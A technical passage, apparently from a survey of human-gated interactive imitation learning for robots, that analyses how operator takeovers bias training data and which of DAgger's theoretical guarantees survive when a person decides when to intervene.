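Takeovers affect later states by changing d(s). If a policy left alone would knock over a cup in 50 of 100 rollouts, and the operator prevents 45 of these accidents, the operator has at most five chances to show the robot how to stand the cup up again. An operator who prevented every accident would have none, and the finished policy would have no example to follow if it knocked over a cup with nobody watching. Hu and colleagues end each episode after an intervention because of a related effect on the later steps of a task.

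### Conspicuous and subtle errors

Suppose a policy makes 100 errors in a batch of rollouts. Half are obvious, such as swinging towards a wall, and the operator catches 90% of them. The other half are subtle, such as gripping an object slightly off centre, and the operator catches 20%.

| Type of error | Errors | Corrected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Subtle | 50 | 10 | 40 |
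| Total | 100 | 55 | 45 |

Conspicuous errors make up half of all errors but 82% of the corrections (45 of 55). Subtle errors make up 89% of the errors the operator missed. Collecting ten times as many rollouts would give ten times as many corrections in the same proportions.

In the tunnel-exploration study by Jiang and colleagues, the robot made a subtle error in one of the four tunnels. It ran into no serious trouble until late in the mission, when it chose a long passage it had already explored over a short unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. Novices mostly reacted to clear signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped moving, and this error produced no such signs. The study also ended each run at the first intervention, so anyone who had stepped in earlier never saw the wrong turn.

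### When reweighting can help

A team that knows the catch rates can correct the imbalance by weighting each label by 1/g. In the example, each conspicuous correction is weighted by 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and each subtle one by 1/0.2, or 5. Each group then has a total weight of 50, the number of errors of that kind the policy made.

The reweighting makes the training data noisier, because ten examples now carry half the weight. A standard measure of effective sample size is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). Here it is 10,000 / 306, so the 55 corrections are equivalent to about 33 equally weighted ones.

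Dividing by g corrects only for the operator's choice of what to label. To match the states the policy would visit on its own, the weight must be d_π(s) / (d(s) · g(s)), where d_π(s) is how often the policy alone would visit s. This weight is undefined if the operator never takes over in s or if earlier takeovers always keep the robot away from s, and no other weight would help because the data then has no labels for s.

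In practice, g is also unknown. A team can estimate it from the recordings, but these may not contain what the operator reacted to. Suppose the same camera image appears 100 times, and in ten of those cases the operator hears the object slipping and takes over to tighten the grip. Every label for that image is then "tighten the grip", although this was necessary only 10% of the time. Weighting can't fix this, because the policy's input doesn't distinguish the two situations. The original demonstrations help if they include the same image with a secure grip.

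Statisticians have studied the same difficulty in other fields. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) recovers exact answers by assuming that, given the recorded information, whether a label is missing doesn't depend on the label's value, and that every kind of case has a probability of being labelled that stays above zero. If the decision-maker sees more than was recorded, the paper derives a range of possible answers for certain measures of error.

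### The missing outcome

A takeover also leaves a gap in the data, because nobody sees what the robot would have done next. If the robot would have recovered, the takeover was unnecessary, but the recording looks the same as one of a necessary takeover.

The operator's selection of training data is an example of the selective labels problem, in which a person's decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates the problem with bail, where a court can learn whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. The paper also cites findings that tests of credit-scoring algorithms on approved applicants gave misleading estimates of the algorithms' accuracy for all applicants.

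It is a mistake to judge a robot policy only by the rollouts the operator didn't interrupt. Suppose the operator leaves 60 of 100 rollouts alone and 54 of those succeed. The success rate among the 60 is 90%, but without interruptions the policy's rate over all 100 could be anywhere from 54%, if it would have failed in all 40 interrupted rollouts, to 94%, if it would have succeeded in all of them.

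Operators may doubt their own takeovers. One experienced participant in the tunnel study said afterwards that if they had been more patient, they might have seen the robot return to the most efficient task by itself.

A needless takeover does little harm in HG-DAgger if the operator's action is also a good one. It mainly wastes the operator's effort and shifts the labels towards things the policy could already do. It does more harm in methods that penalise the robot's last actions before a takeover, because these methods then teach the policy to avoid behaviour that was working.

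### Replaying the takeover in simulation

One way to estimate what would have happened without a takeover is to simulate the robot from that moment with the policy still in control. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for self-driving cars that drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators on board.

They first ran the car's software, in the version it was using that day, from its recorded position and speed. Other road users initially moved as recorded. If the simulated car overlapped with one of them, a model of human collision avoidance replaced that road user's recorded movement, because people respond to what a car does. For instance, if the operator took over to stop the car from slowing needlessly, the driver behind had no reason to brake in the recording. A simple replay would then show a rear-end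 collision that the driver would probably have avoided.

The simulations produced contact for 29 of the takeovers, less than 0.1%. This percentage doesn't measure how many takeovers were needed, because the count included every time automated driving ended, and only a tiny fraction of those were for safety reasons. A takeover can also be worthwhile without preventing a collision, for example if the car is blocking traffic. Although each simulation covers only a few seconds, Schwall and colleagues describe the simulations as informative but not definitive.

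Robot arm runs are harder to replay because the result may depend on friction or the way a cloth folds. *RESCUE* avoids this problem by studying failures that occurred in simulation. The software restarts from a saved point at least four times, with small random changes to the arm's movements, and counts how often the policy succeeds. Before relying on these counts, the researchers check that a restart without the changes reproduces the original run.

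The same restarts can test whether an intervention helps. The scripted recovery manoeuvre that rescued many failures in one setting reduced the chance of success in others. If the only response was to stop and reset the scene, even a detector that spotted every failure immediately could interrupt only 2.0 to 3.3% of the runs that would have succeeded before the needless resets took more time than the early stops saved. A human takeover is usually quicker than a reset, so an operator can raise more false alarms than this before losing time overall.

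Whether a takeover was necessary also depends on the policy. *RoboRecover* (2026) found that some states that were difficult for one policy were recoverable for another. It collected correction data in simulated situations where π0.5 recovered less than 40% of the time and at least one other policy recovered more than 60% of the time. This selects training data by measured recovery rates instead of an operator's impression. Because retraining changes the policy, a takeover that was necessary in an early round may be unnecessary in a later one, so a team would have to measure recovery rates again for each new policy.

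### Leaving the robot alone on purpose

The other way to learn what would have happened without a takeover is to have the software occasionally leave the policy in control when the operator tries to take over, and record the result. These cases have to be chosen at random, because an operator would probably choose the ones that look harmless.

Suppose a team lets the robot continue 20 times when the operator would have taken over, and the robot recovers eight times. The best estimate is that 40% of takeovers are needless, but with so few trials the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. A precise estimate would require letting the robot fail many more times.

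Withholding control from the operator could cause damage or injury, so it is suitable only for tasks such as folding a towel, with an emergency stop that always works. It could also affect the data. If the controls sometimes don't respond, operators may start to take over earlier or push harder, which changes the behaviour the team wants to measure. Kelly and colleagues had a similar objection to DAgger's random switching. A signal showing when control has been withheld would reduce operators' confusion, but it wouldn't stop them from changing their habits.

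### Takeovers at bottlenecks

The operator's selection can also reduce the amount of labelling. In ordinary DAgger, a 30-second task recorded 20 times a second requires 600 labels per rollout, most of them for movements the policy already makes well. An operator who intervenes for three seconds provides only 60 labels, concentrated where the policy performed poorly.

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) bases an algorithm on this idea. Mandlekar and colleagues define a bottleneck as a part of the task that requires a precise sequence of actions, such as inserting a pod into a coffee machine. They argue that people tend to take over when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through. The takeovers then show where the bottlenecks are and how to get past them. They present this as an insight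 and don't report how many takeovers happened at each stage.

Measurements by Ai and colleagues support this. They plotted how often operators had control at each stage of a task over four rounds. When the robot packed books into a basket, interventions while it picked up the books fell substantially by the last round, but interventions still peaked when both grippers had to lift the basket by its handles. In a breakfast task, interventions faded for opening the drawer and picking up the first piece of bread, but remained for the second piece, which was smaller and needed more precise alignment.

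Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), designed by Mandlekar and colleagues, keeps the robot's own steps as well as the corrections. It stores them separately and draws half of each training batch from each store, so with 9,000 robot steps and 1,000 human steps, each human step counts nine times as much as a robot step. The policy learns from the corrections how to get through the bottleneck, while the robot's steps keep the rest of its behaviour from changing much. If that behaviour did change much, the new policy might make different mistakes and no longer reach the states where the corrections apply.

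The IWR experiments used two simulated tasks, threading a rod through a ring with one operator supervising and operating a coffee machine with three. Every method except the original policy used the same amount of additional human-controlled data.

| Method | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Extra full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
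| All steps, equal weight per step | 74.7% | – |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

These success rates are the best across all saved versions of each policy, so they are somewhat optimistic. IWR also reached 87.3% on the threading task when it learned from data collected for HG-DAgger, so its advantage came mainly from how it used the data rather than from better-chosen takeovers.

Later results don't consistently favour this kind of weighting. Ai and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with Sirius's similar weighting, in which corrections make up half of the training samples. After four rounds, HG-DAgger succeeded 92.8% of the time at moving strawberries and 90.0% at fetching a radio from a fridge, compared with 78.8% and 71.6% for Sirius. Imitating every step reached 88.0% on the fridge task but 10.8% on the strawberry task, probably because the policy copied its own mistakes.

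IWR also doesn't balance different kinds of correction. In the earlier example, all 55 corrections would get the same extra weight, and 82% of them would still address conspicuous errors.

### Mixed-quality corrections on a humanoid

Weighting the corrections more heavily makes sense only if they are good. *ROVE* assumes that many are poor, at least on a humanoid with dexterous hands. An operator in a motion-capture suit has to match the robot's pose before taking over, and can't feel the forces on the robot's hands. Even skilled operators often hesitate or pull the hand back at first.

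ROVE therefore divides an intervention into an adaptation stage, in which the operator gets used to the robot's position, and a recovery stage, which begins once the operator is making clear progress. It subtracts one point for every step, and 500 when a rollout fails or the adaptation stage ends. The hesitant movements during adaptation are then scored as poorly as the approach to a failure, while the recovery gets credit for completing the task.

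A neural network learns from these scores to estimate how well things can go from each state. The estimate is deliberately optimistic. Suppose half of the recordings from some state end with a score of 0 and half with −500. The average is −250, but weighting outcomes above the estimate nine times as heavily as those below it gives an estimate of −50. One clumsy rescue therefore does little to lower the estimate for a state from which other rescues succeeded.

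The robot's policy trains on all the actions, with the 30% that improve most on expectations labelled good and the rest labelled bad. At run time, the system steers the policy towards the good ones. So after the operator has chosen where to intervene, the system uses the value estimate to select which parts of the intervention to favour.

Over three rounds, success at erasing a whiteboard rose from 45% to 80%, and success at putting bread in a toaster rose from 56.7% to 86.7%. The placement of the boundary seemed to matter. In a version of the whiteboard test with a longer planning horizon, moving the penalty from the end of the adaptation stage to the moment of takeover lowered success from 65% to 50%. The test had one trial for each of 20 marks on the board, so the difference was three successes.

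ROVE can choose among recorded actions, but it can't supply data from situations that the operator never let the robot reach. The team partly addresses this by starting some episodes partway through the task, so that the data don't depend entirely on how far the policy gets when it starts from the beginning.

### Differences between operators

Two people watching the same policy can produce quite different datasets. Ai and colleagues had three operators with different levels of experience train a robot to hang up a mug. Each collected 25 episodes per round for three rounds.

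| Operator | Share of time in control, round 1 | Share over all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16.1% | 11.8% |
| B | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| C | 16.4% | 14.7% |

In the first round, operator B was in control more than twice as much as the others, but the gap narrowed later. If the rounds were about equally long, the operators were in control for an average of roughly 10%, 13% and 14% of the time over rounds two and three. B may have become more tolerant, or B's larger set of corrections may have improved the policy faster. The data don't show which, because each operator's corrections were used to train that operator's own sequence of policies.

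The situation can affect when operators intervene more than their experience does. In the tunnel study, the choice of tunnel explained about 30% of the variation in when people intervened, and expertise explained about 7%. Most of the remaining variation had other sources, so people with similar experience still differed considerably. All eight participants in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues tended to take over after progress had slowed, but the quality of their corrections varied. Operators may therefore agree on what looks like trouble but differ in how soon they react and how well they fix it.

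Some operators are cautious near any hazard, even when the robot is handling it well. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan show a simulated drive in which a trigger trained to imitate human takeovers requested help at a safe moment. They suggest that it learned this caution from people. This is only one example, but it shows how an operator's bias could carry over to an automatic trigger.

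Pooling data from several people may average out some of these differences, but few studies measure this. Mandlekar and colleagues used three operators for the coffee task, but each trained a separate policy. IWR's success rate had a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points on that task, compared with 5.0 on the threading task, which had a single operator. Differences between operators probably account for part of the wider spread, although the tasks differed too.

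In theory, differences between operators can be useful. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies selective labels when several people make the decisions. If a team assigns rollouts to operators at random, patient operators will let some situations play out that strict ones would interrupt. Those rollouts supply some of the missing outcomes without anyone having to hold back a takeover.

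When operators take turns with the same robot, each changes the behaviour that the next one sees. If one teaches the robot to pass through the lower of two gaps in a wall, the next will correct a robot that already heads for the lower gap. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, measured this effect with scripted users in two simulated tasks. They ran the whole training process with three users, then repeated it without one of them.

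The missing user's corrections had changed where and why the others stepped in, but not how often. When users took over fully, this had little effect on the final policy. Pathak and Krishna retrained the robot on the remaining users' original corrections, in their original order, and compared the result with a policy from a run in which the missing user never took part. The two differed by no more than random variation in training. When users only nudged the robot 30% of the way towards their preferred action, the difference was 1.5 to 1.7 times that variation. A nudged action is still 70% the robot's own, so it also reflects what earlier users taught. However, the scripted users had fixed preferences, while real operators may also adjust their standards to the robot's current behaviour.

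### How the selection changes during training

The mix of corrections changes from round to round even if the operator's catch rates stay the same. Suppose each correction in the earlier example prevents one error in the next batch. The policy then makes five conspicuous errors and 40 subtle ones. The operator corrects an average of 4.5 conspicuous errors and 8 subtle ones, so subtle errors rise from 18% of the corrections to 64%. Repeated rounds therefore undo some of the original imbalance, if the operator can see the subtle errors.

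The drop in takeovers overstates the policy's progress, though. Takeovers fall by 77%, from 55 to 12.5, while errors fall by only 55%, from 100 to 45. If the operator also relaxes and catches 10% of subtle errors instead of 20%, takeovers fall by 85% with no further improvement in the policy.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* assumes that operators will tolerate more error as they come to trust the policy. In their experiment, Zhu, Meger and Dudek asked the operator to do this as the policy improved, so their data don't show how much more error operators would tolerate without being asked.

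Trust may also have the opposite effect, since people in the shape-placing experiment by Wang and colleagues were stricter with the reliable robot. A stricter operator would add many needless corrections in later rounds, while a relaxed one would leave small errors uncorrected. No study here followed the same operators' standards over many rounds of real training, so it is unclear which tendency is stronger.

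Showing operators what the current policy can do may at least keep their expectations up to date. Korkmaz and Bıyık had participants watch three rollouts of the original policy before they began, and showed them the retrained policy after each round.

A team can also check progress with unassisted trials. In the experiments by Ai and colleagues, takeovers per episode fell by 63% over four rounds and the time under human control fell by 72%. Operators becoming more relaxed could alone have produced this decline, but the final policies' high success rates without help show that the robot had improved too.

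## Which of DAgger's guarantees survive when a person holds the gate

HG-DAgger keeps most of DAgger's procedure, but Kelly and colleagues don't prove a bound for it. DAgger's proof relies on labels that a human-gated system never collects, though part of the argument still works without them.

### The bounds for cloning and for DAgger

Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of a policy π, and let π* be the expert's policy. Let ε be the error rate of π, the average chance per step that its action differs from the expert's.

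Ross and colleagues give two bounds, which differ in where ε is measured. In behavioural cloning, ε is the error rate in states that the expert visits, and

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

If a policy errs at a rate of ε per step, the chance of at least one mistake in T steps is at most Tε. A mistake can spoil up to T steps, so the expected extra cost is at most T²ε. With one error per thousand steps, that is 40 units in a 200-step task.

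If ε is the error rate in states that the policy itself visits, a better bound holds:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards and finishes the task. With u = 5, the bound on extra cost falls from 40 units to 1 at the same error rate. An expert can correct a small swerve within a few steps, so u is small. If the wrong action makes the robot drop a glass, u can be as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

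The proof replaces the policy with the expert one step at a time, using hypothetical takeovers that nobody has to perform. It compares a run in which the expert takes over after step t with one in which the expert takes over after step t − 1. The two runs differ only in who acts at step t, so their expected costs differ by at most u times the chance that the policy and expert disagree at that step. Adding up all T steps gives a bound of uTε.

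### The no-regret proof

The second bound is useful only if training can produce a low error rate in the policy's own states, which change whenever the policy does. Ross and colleagues deal with this by treating training as a repeated game:

1. In round i, the learner commits to a policy πᵢ and runs it.
2. The expert labels every state in those runs. The labels define a loss ℓᵢ(π) for any policy π, which is its average error in the states that πᵢ visited.
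3. The learner trains the next policy on the labels from all rounds so far, a rule known as Follow-the-Leader.
4. Let ε_N be the average loss over N rounds of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. The regret γ_N is the average of ℓᵢ(πᵢ) minus ε_N. If the losses are strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point), γ_N shrinks roughly as 1/N.
5. The average of ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is therefore at most ε_N + γ_N. At least one policy does as well as the average, so its error rate in its own states is at most ε_N + γ_N.
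6. Put that error rate into the second bound. After roughly uT rounds the regret adds only a constant, so this policy's cost is at most J(π*) + uTε_N plus a constant.

Steps 2 and 5 rely on the expert's labels. The loss ℓᵢ(πᵢ) equals the policy's error rate in the states it visits only because the expert labelled all of those states or a fair sample of them.

DAgger also lets the expert act with probability β at each step, which changes which states the robot visits. Ross and colleagues show that, over a rollout of T steps, this shifts the distribution of states by at most 2Tβ, on a scale where 2 means no overlap. The bound is therefore informative only when β is below 1/T, meaning the expert acts less than once per rollout on average. For this reason, the proof requires the average β to approach zero over the rounds.

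These conditions aren't met in practice even without a human gate. Neural network losses aren't strongly convex. With a fixed number of rollouts per round, the general version of the theorem needs a number of rounds proportional to T², which is 40,000 for a 200-step task, ignoring constants, while Kelly and colleagues trained for five rounds. The theorem also guarantees only that some policy in the sequence is good. DAgger picks one by validation, whereas HG-DAgger returns the last.

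Programs can at least meet the labelling condition, as the larger language model did in Li and colleagues' software-repair experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove a regret guarantee for another DAgger variant for language models, again assuming that an expert is available in the states the learner visits.

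### What changes with a human gate

For HG-DAgger, steps 3 to 5 still work if ℓᵢ is defined over the operator-controlled states alone, with the same convexity requirement. Some policy in the sequence will then imitate the operator well in the situations where the operator takes over. Step 6 fails because the second bound requires the error rate across all the states the policy visits.

Without operator labels for the steps the policy controls, its error over a whole rollout can be very uncertain. Suppose the operator controls 15% of the steps and the policy agrees with the operator on 99% of those. Across the whole rollout, the policy could disagree with the operator on anywhere from 0.15% of steps, if it agrees on all the others, to 85.15%, if it disagrees on all the others. An attentive operator would have interrupted long before disagreement reached the upper figure, but HG-DAgger's loss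 doesn't take into account the operator's choice not to interrupt.

Takeovers can also shift the states the robot reaches by only a limited amount. A rollout is identical to the policy's own until the first takeover, so the state distributions with and without takeovers differ by at most twice the probability that a rollout contains a takeover. If operators take over in 30% of rollouts, the difference is at most 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 2. The difference disappears as takeovers become rare, but operators then provide few new labels.

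The gate varies with the policy, the person and the day. The regret argument still holds, because it applies to any sequence of losses, even one that an adversary chooses. But its conclusion is weaker, because each policy's loss depends on the gate in its own round. If a strict operator supervises on Monday and a lenient one on Tuesday, a loss that counts objections may be lowest for Tuesday's policy simply because the lenient operator objects less often.

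### Expert Intervention Learning's theorem and counterexample

Spencer and colleagues extend steps 4 and 5 to any loss on which training has no regret. Some policy in the sequence then has an expected loss of at most ε_N + γ_N in the situations that it brings about itself. They draw three corollaries, depending on what the loss contains:

- **Only the "good enough" and "bad" labels.** The policy is near-optimal on the bounds loss, which compares each action's score with a threshold. An emergency stop provides enough feedback for this.
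- **Only the operator's actions.** The policy is near-optimal at imitating recoveries. Spencer and colleagues identify this case with HG-DAgger and warn that the policy may be arbitrarily bad at avoiding takeovers.
- **Both.** The policy is near-optimal on the weighted sum of the two losses.

Their counterexample for the recovery-only case is the pair of junctions described earlier, where turning left at the first leads to a second, at which the operator takes over and turns left. Four policies are possible:

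| First junction | Second junction | Penalty for bad states | Imitation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

No policy can have a lower imitation loss than the one that turns left twice, so it has zero regret and retraining has nothing to correct. Making the second junction more dangerous would make each visit worse without changing the loss, so the policy's performance can be arbitrarily bad.

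### When the original demonstrations help

HG-DAgger's original demonstrations repair the counterexample if they show the right turn and the policy can fit all the data.

The demonstrations also preserve a version of cloning's bound. If they make up a share w of the pooled data and the policy's average error over the pool is e, its error on the demonstrations is at most e/w. Leaving aside the gap between training data and new data, its cost is then at most J(π*) + T²e/w. In the driving experiments by Kelly and colleagues, demonstrations supplied 10,000 of at most 20,000 labels, so w was at least one half. The bound on the policy's extra cost is therefore at most twice that of a cloned policy with error rate e, but it is still quadratic in T, which DAgger was meant to improve.

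Demonstrations don't help if the robot makes a bad choice in a state the demonstrators never visited. Suppose a robot knocks a cup sideways and can then either lift its gripper or drag the cup towards the edge of the table. It drags the cup, and the operator takes over at the edge and pulls it back. The demonstrations contain no displaced cups, and the correction starts at the edge, so there is no label for the state in which the robot chose to drag. Under DAgger, the expert would have labelled that state.

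They can also fail if the policy cannot tell the two situations apart. Suppose both junctions look the same to the robot's camera, and the data contain 50 demonstrations of turning right at the first and 20 rescues that turn left at the second. A policy that matches the mix of labels will turn left at the first junction 29% of the time (20 out of 70). Each of these turns leads to another rescue and another "left" label, which makes the problem worse.

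The experiments don't show how often this happens. The robot car weaved under HG-DAgger after a single example drive, which fits the warning about policies that learn mostly from recoveries. The policies that Ai and colleagues trained succeeded in most trials, although no theorem guaranteed that they would.

### What the bounds loss adds

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) fixes the problem in the example by labelling the first left turn as bad, so policies that turn left incur a penalty even if they copy the rescue perfectly. The guarantee for the combined loss depends on several assumptions.

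One assumption is that the operator enforces a fixed standard without delay. If takeovers depend on recent progress, as in the model by Teegavarapu and colleagues, the same state can be acceptable in one rollout and unacceptable in another. Including recent history in the state would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help if the operator's standards drift. Late takeovers also violate the assumption. When takeovers were late on the simulated highway, EIL did worse than HG-DAgger, even though EIL has the stronger theorem.

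Spencer and colleagues also treat the episode as ending at takeover. This removes the mixture problem, because every state before then comes from the policy alone. Hu and colleagues get a similar separation in practice by ending each episode after the intervention. However, the theorem then doesn't cover what the policy does after a handback, and a trained robot working alone keeps going after it enters a bad state.

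The losses must also be convex. They are convex if the score Q is a weighted sum of fixed features, as it was on the robot car, but generally not if Q is a neural network. The fast 1/N rate requires strong convexity, which these losses have only with an extra term, such as a penalty on large weights.

Even with all these assumptions, a low bounds loss doesn't guarantee few takeovers. The table above counts bad states, whereas the loss in the theorem measures whether Q puts each visited action on the correct side of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0, and Q gives the left turn a score of 1 and the right turn, which the robot has never tried, a score of 2. The left turn is labeled "bad" and scores above the threshold, so the loss is zero. But the policy picks the action with the lowest score, so it keeps turning left. A demonstration of the right turn would fix this, as would scoring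 untried actions below the threshold.

### When cloning avoids the quadratic penalty

The case for corrections also depends on how badly cloning does without them. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the quadratic penalty is not inevitable. They study cloning that maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions, which is already common practice. With n demonstrations, a finite set Π of candidate policies and total reward between 0 and R, the learned policy falls short of the expert by at most

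8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The formula does not contain T. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 14% of R, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If the robot can earn up to 1 per step, R equals T and the bound grows linearly.

The older analysis bounds the error at each step and multiplies by T to get the chance of any mistake during an episode. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly. The policy and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance of any disagreement is the same whichever of them acts. If that chance is low when the expert acts, it is just as low when the policy acts, without the usual compounding of errors.

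The result holds only if the expert always chooses the same action in the same state and the set of candidate policies includes the expert's exact policy. The size of that set also must not grow with T, and it typically doesn't when one network handles every time step. Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method can do better in general for the same number of episodes. Their proof uses an example with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which u is 1. DAgger can still help if each time step has its own policy, because u then replaces R in the bound.

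Foster and colleagues also trained policies for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game at several task lengths. As the task got longer, the shortfall, measured on a scale that did not depend on length, stayed level for the robot and fell slightly for the game.

Human operators rarely meet the conditions. They don't repeat their movements exactly. If the expert is random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T² in the worst case, for both interactive methods and cloning. Operators also react to things that the policy can't observe, so there may be no candidate policy that matches them. Foster and colleagues leave a thorough study of such mismatches to later work.

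*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) classifies problems by the mismatch between the states the policy visits and those the expert visits, measured by C, the largest ratio of how often the policy visits a state to how often the expert does.

| Regime | Can the policy match the expert? | Do the demonstrations cover the policy's states? | Extra cost of cloning |
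|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Approaches zero with enough data |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, with a finite C | At most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε |
| Hard | No | No | Up to T²ε |

With 200 steps, one error per thousand steps and u = 5, a C of 10 gives a bound of 10 units. Once C exceeds 40, the bound is no better than the original 40. Spencer and colleagues show that in the Goldilocks regime, a good simulator and the original demonstrations can reduce error growth to linear without further help from the expert. Only the hard regime requires an interactive expert. They find that common simulated benchmarks belong to the easy regime and speculate that many real problems belong to the Goldilocks regime.

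The same reasoning gives HG-DAgger a conditional guarantee. Here ε is measured over the pooled demonstrations and corrections, and C compares the finished policy's states with that pool. If the operator's actions match the expert's, the policy's error rate in its own states is at most Cε, and its cost is at most J(π*) + TCuε. Corrections help by adding states that the demonstrations lack. But C is infinite if the policy visits any state in which no human ever acted, which is also why reweighting fails. C is hard to measure for a policy that works from camera images.

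### Counting labels instead of episodes

Foster and colleagues count whole episodes, but human-gated training saves effort by labelling only part of each one. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labels and find a clear advantage for interaction. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the rollout and asks the expert for the right action. It then updates the policy and repeats. After N labels, the policy's shortfall is at most

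uT · (ln|Π| + 2 ln(1/δ)) / N

Li and Zhang still assume that the expert is consistent and that Π contains the expert's policy. They let an interactive label cost k times as much as one step of an ordinary demonstration. Interaction then has the better guarantee when k is well below R/u, which is 100 if R is 1,000 and u is 10. In tests on four simulated robots, with trained networks as experts, STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels.

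A second version, WARM-STAGGER, starts from demonstrations, as HG-DAgger does. It considers only policies that reproduce all the demonstrations, then collects labels one state at a time. Li and Zhang prove that its guarantee is not much worse than the guarantee from using either the demonstrations or the single-state labels alone.

Of the methods with proven guarantees, Li and Zhang's is the closest to HG-DAgger, but it selects the states to label at random instead of letting an operator choose them. They suggest that a short intervention may take less effort than labelling each of its states separately, but leave that case to future work.

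A team could combine the two by asking the operator, after each rollout, for the right action in one randomly chosen state where they had not taken over. This would supply some of the labels missing from step 2, although takeovers would still affect which states the robot reached. Labels given after the fact can be poor, as the Berkeley students showed, but the operator would give one per rollout instead of hundreds.

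### Guarantees about the takeover rate

Some methods learn only from the fact that a takeover happened, so imitation bounds don't apply to them. For these, Pronovost and colleagues prove that penalising departures from a starting policy π₀ cannot increase the takeover rate. Let I(π) be the takeover rate and D(π) the distance from the starting policy, with D(π₀) = 0. If π minimises I + ωD, then

I(π) + ωD(π) ≤ I(π₀)

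Since D is never negative, I(π) is at most I(π₀). The new policy has fewer takeovers unless the starting policy already had as few as possible. In their analysis, RLIF rewards randomness instead of closeness to π₀, and takeovers can become more frequent if that reward is too large.

The proof assumes that training finds the exact minimum and that the chance of a takeover depends only on the current state and action. In simulations, the method also tolerated delayed takeovers and many random misses and false alarms, but the proof doesn't guarantee this. Fewer takeovers also don't guarantee success at the task. For example, the lander stayed in the air.

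Pronovost and colleagues also give a condition under which takeovers push the policy towards the expert. The supervisor must be more likely to interrupt the policy than the expert doing the same task. If a supervisor would stop the policy in 8% of its steps and the expert in 2%, a small penalty on takeovers moves the policy closer to the expert. A supervisor who is nervous near every obstacle, whoever is driving, may provide no useful direction. The result holds only for small updates, but it depends on when people take over, not on how well they drive afterwards.

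### A guarantee for stopping

When the gate is a computed rule, a proof can cover it too. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study a robot that learns in one environment and works in another, where the same actions may have different effects. The robot has full demonstrations from the first environment, but its recordings from the second include only the states the expert visited, not the expert's actions.

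If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the algorithm finds the candidate policies that reproduce every demonstration and runs one of them. It uses a small set of the others as validators and stops the robot at the first state where any validator would act differently from the policy being run. It stops there because the demonstrations don't determine which action the expert would take.

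Goel and colleagues prove that a robot given n recordings from each environment rarely stops in the familiar one and does little worse than the expert in the new one before it stops. The stopping rate in the familiar environment and the extra cost in the new one, as a share of the maximum, both shrink roughly as √(ln|Π|/n). As in EIL's theorem, the bound includes only cost incurred before the stop, so it omits any cost that follows when a car halts in the middle of a motorway.

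## Human takeover decisions compared with automatic ones

HG-DAgger needs a person to watch the robot constantly, even during long stretches when nothing goes wrong. In the mug-hanging experiment by Ai and colleagues, the three operators spent at least four-fifths of the time only watching, and by the third round 40 to 55% of each operator's episodes needed no takeover. Robot-gated methods leave the watching to software. It is hard to tell whether they choose worse moments for takeovers than people do, because most comparisons change something besides the timing, such as the number of corrections or who decides when the robot resumes control.

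### How the main automatic gates work

**EnsembleDAgger.** Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, measure doubt with an ensemble of networks, as HG-DAgger later did. The policy keeps control only if the spread σ of the networks' proposed actions is small and their average ā is close to the expert's action a:

|a − ā| ≤ Δ and σ ≤ σ_max

*CubeDAgger* (2025) explains that the expert has to supply an action at every step for this check. The gate therefore doesn't reduce the attention required of the expert, although it does make training safer.

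**ThriftyDAgger.** Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, keep the ensemble's disagreement as a measure of novelty and add a measure of risk:

Risk = 1 − Q(s, a)

Here Q estimates the policy's chance of finishing the task, with later success counting slightly less. The robot requests help when either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. The user sets a budget for these requests, such as 1% of time steps, and the software sets each threshold at the 99th percentile of the values seen so far. Because either threshold can trigger a request, the total can exceed the budget. In one task, novelty triggered a switch at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, nearly 2% in total. The handback conditions are stricter than the takeover conditions, as in LazyDAgger.

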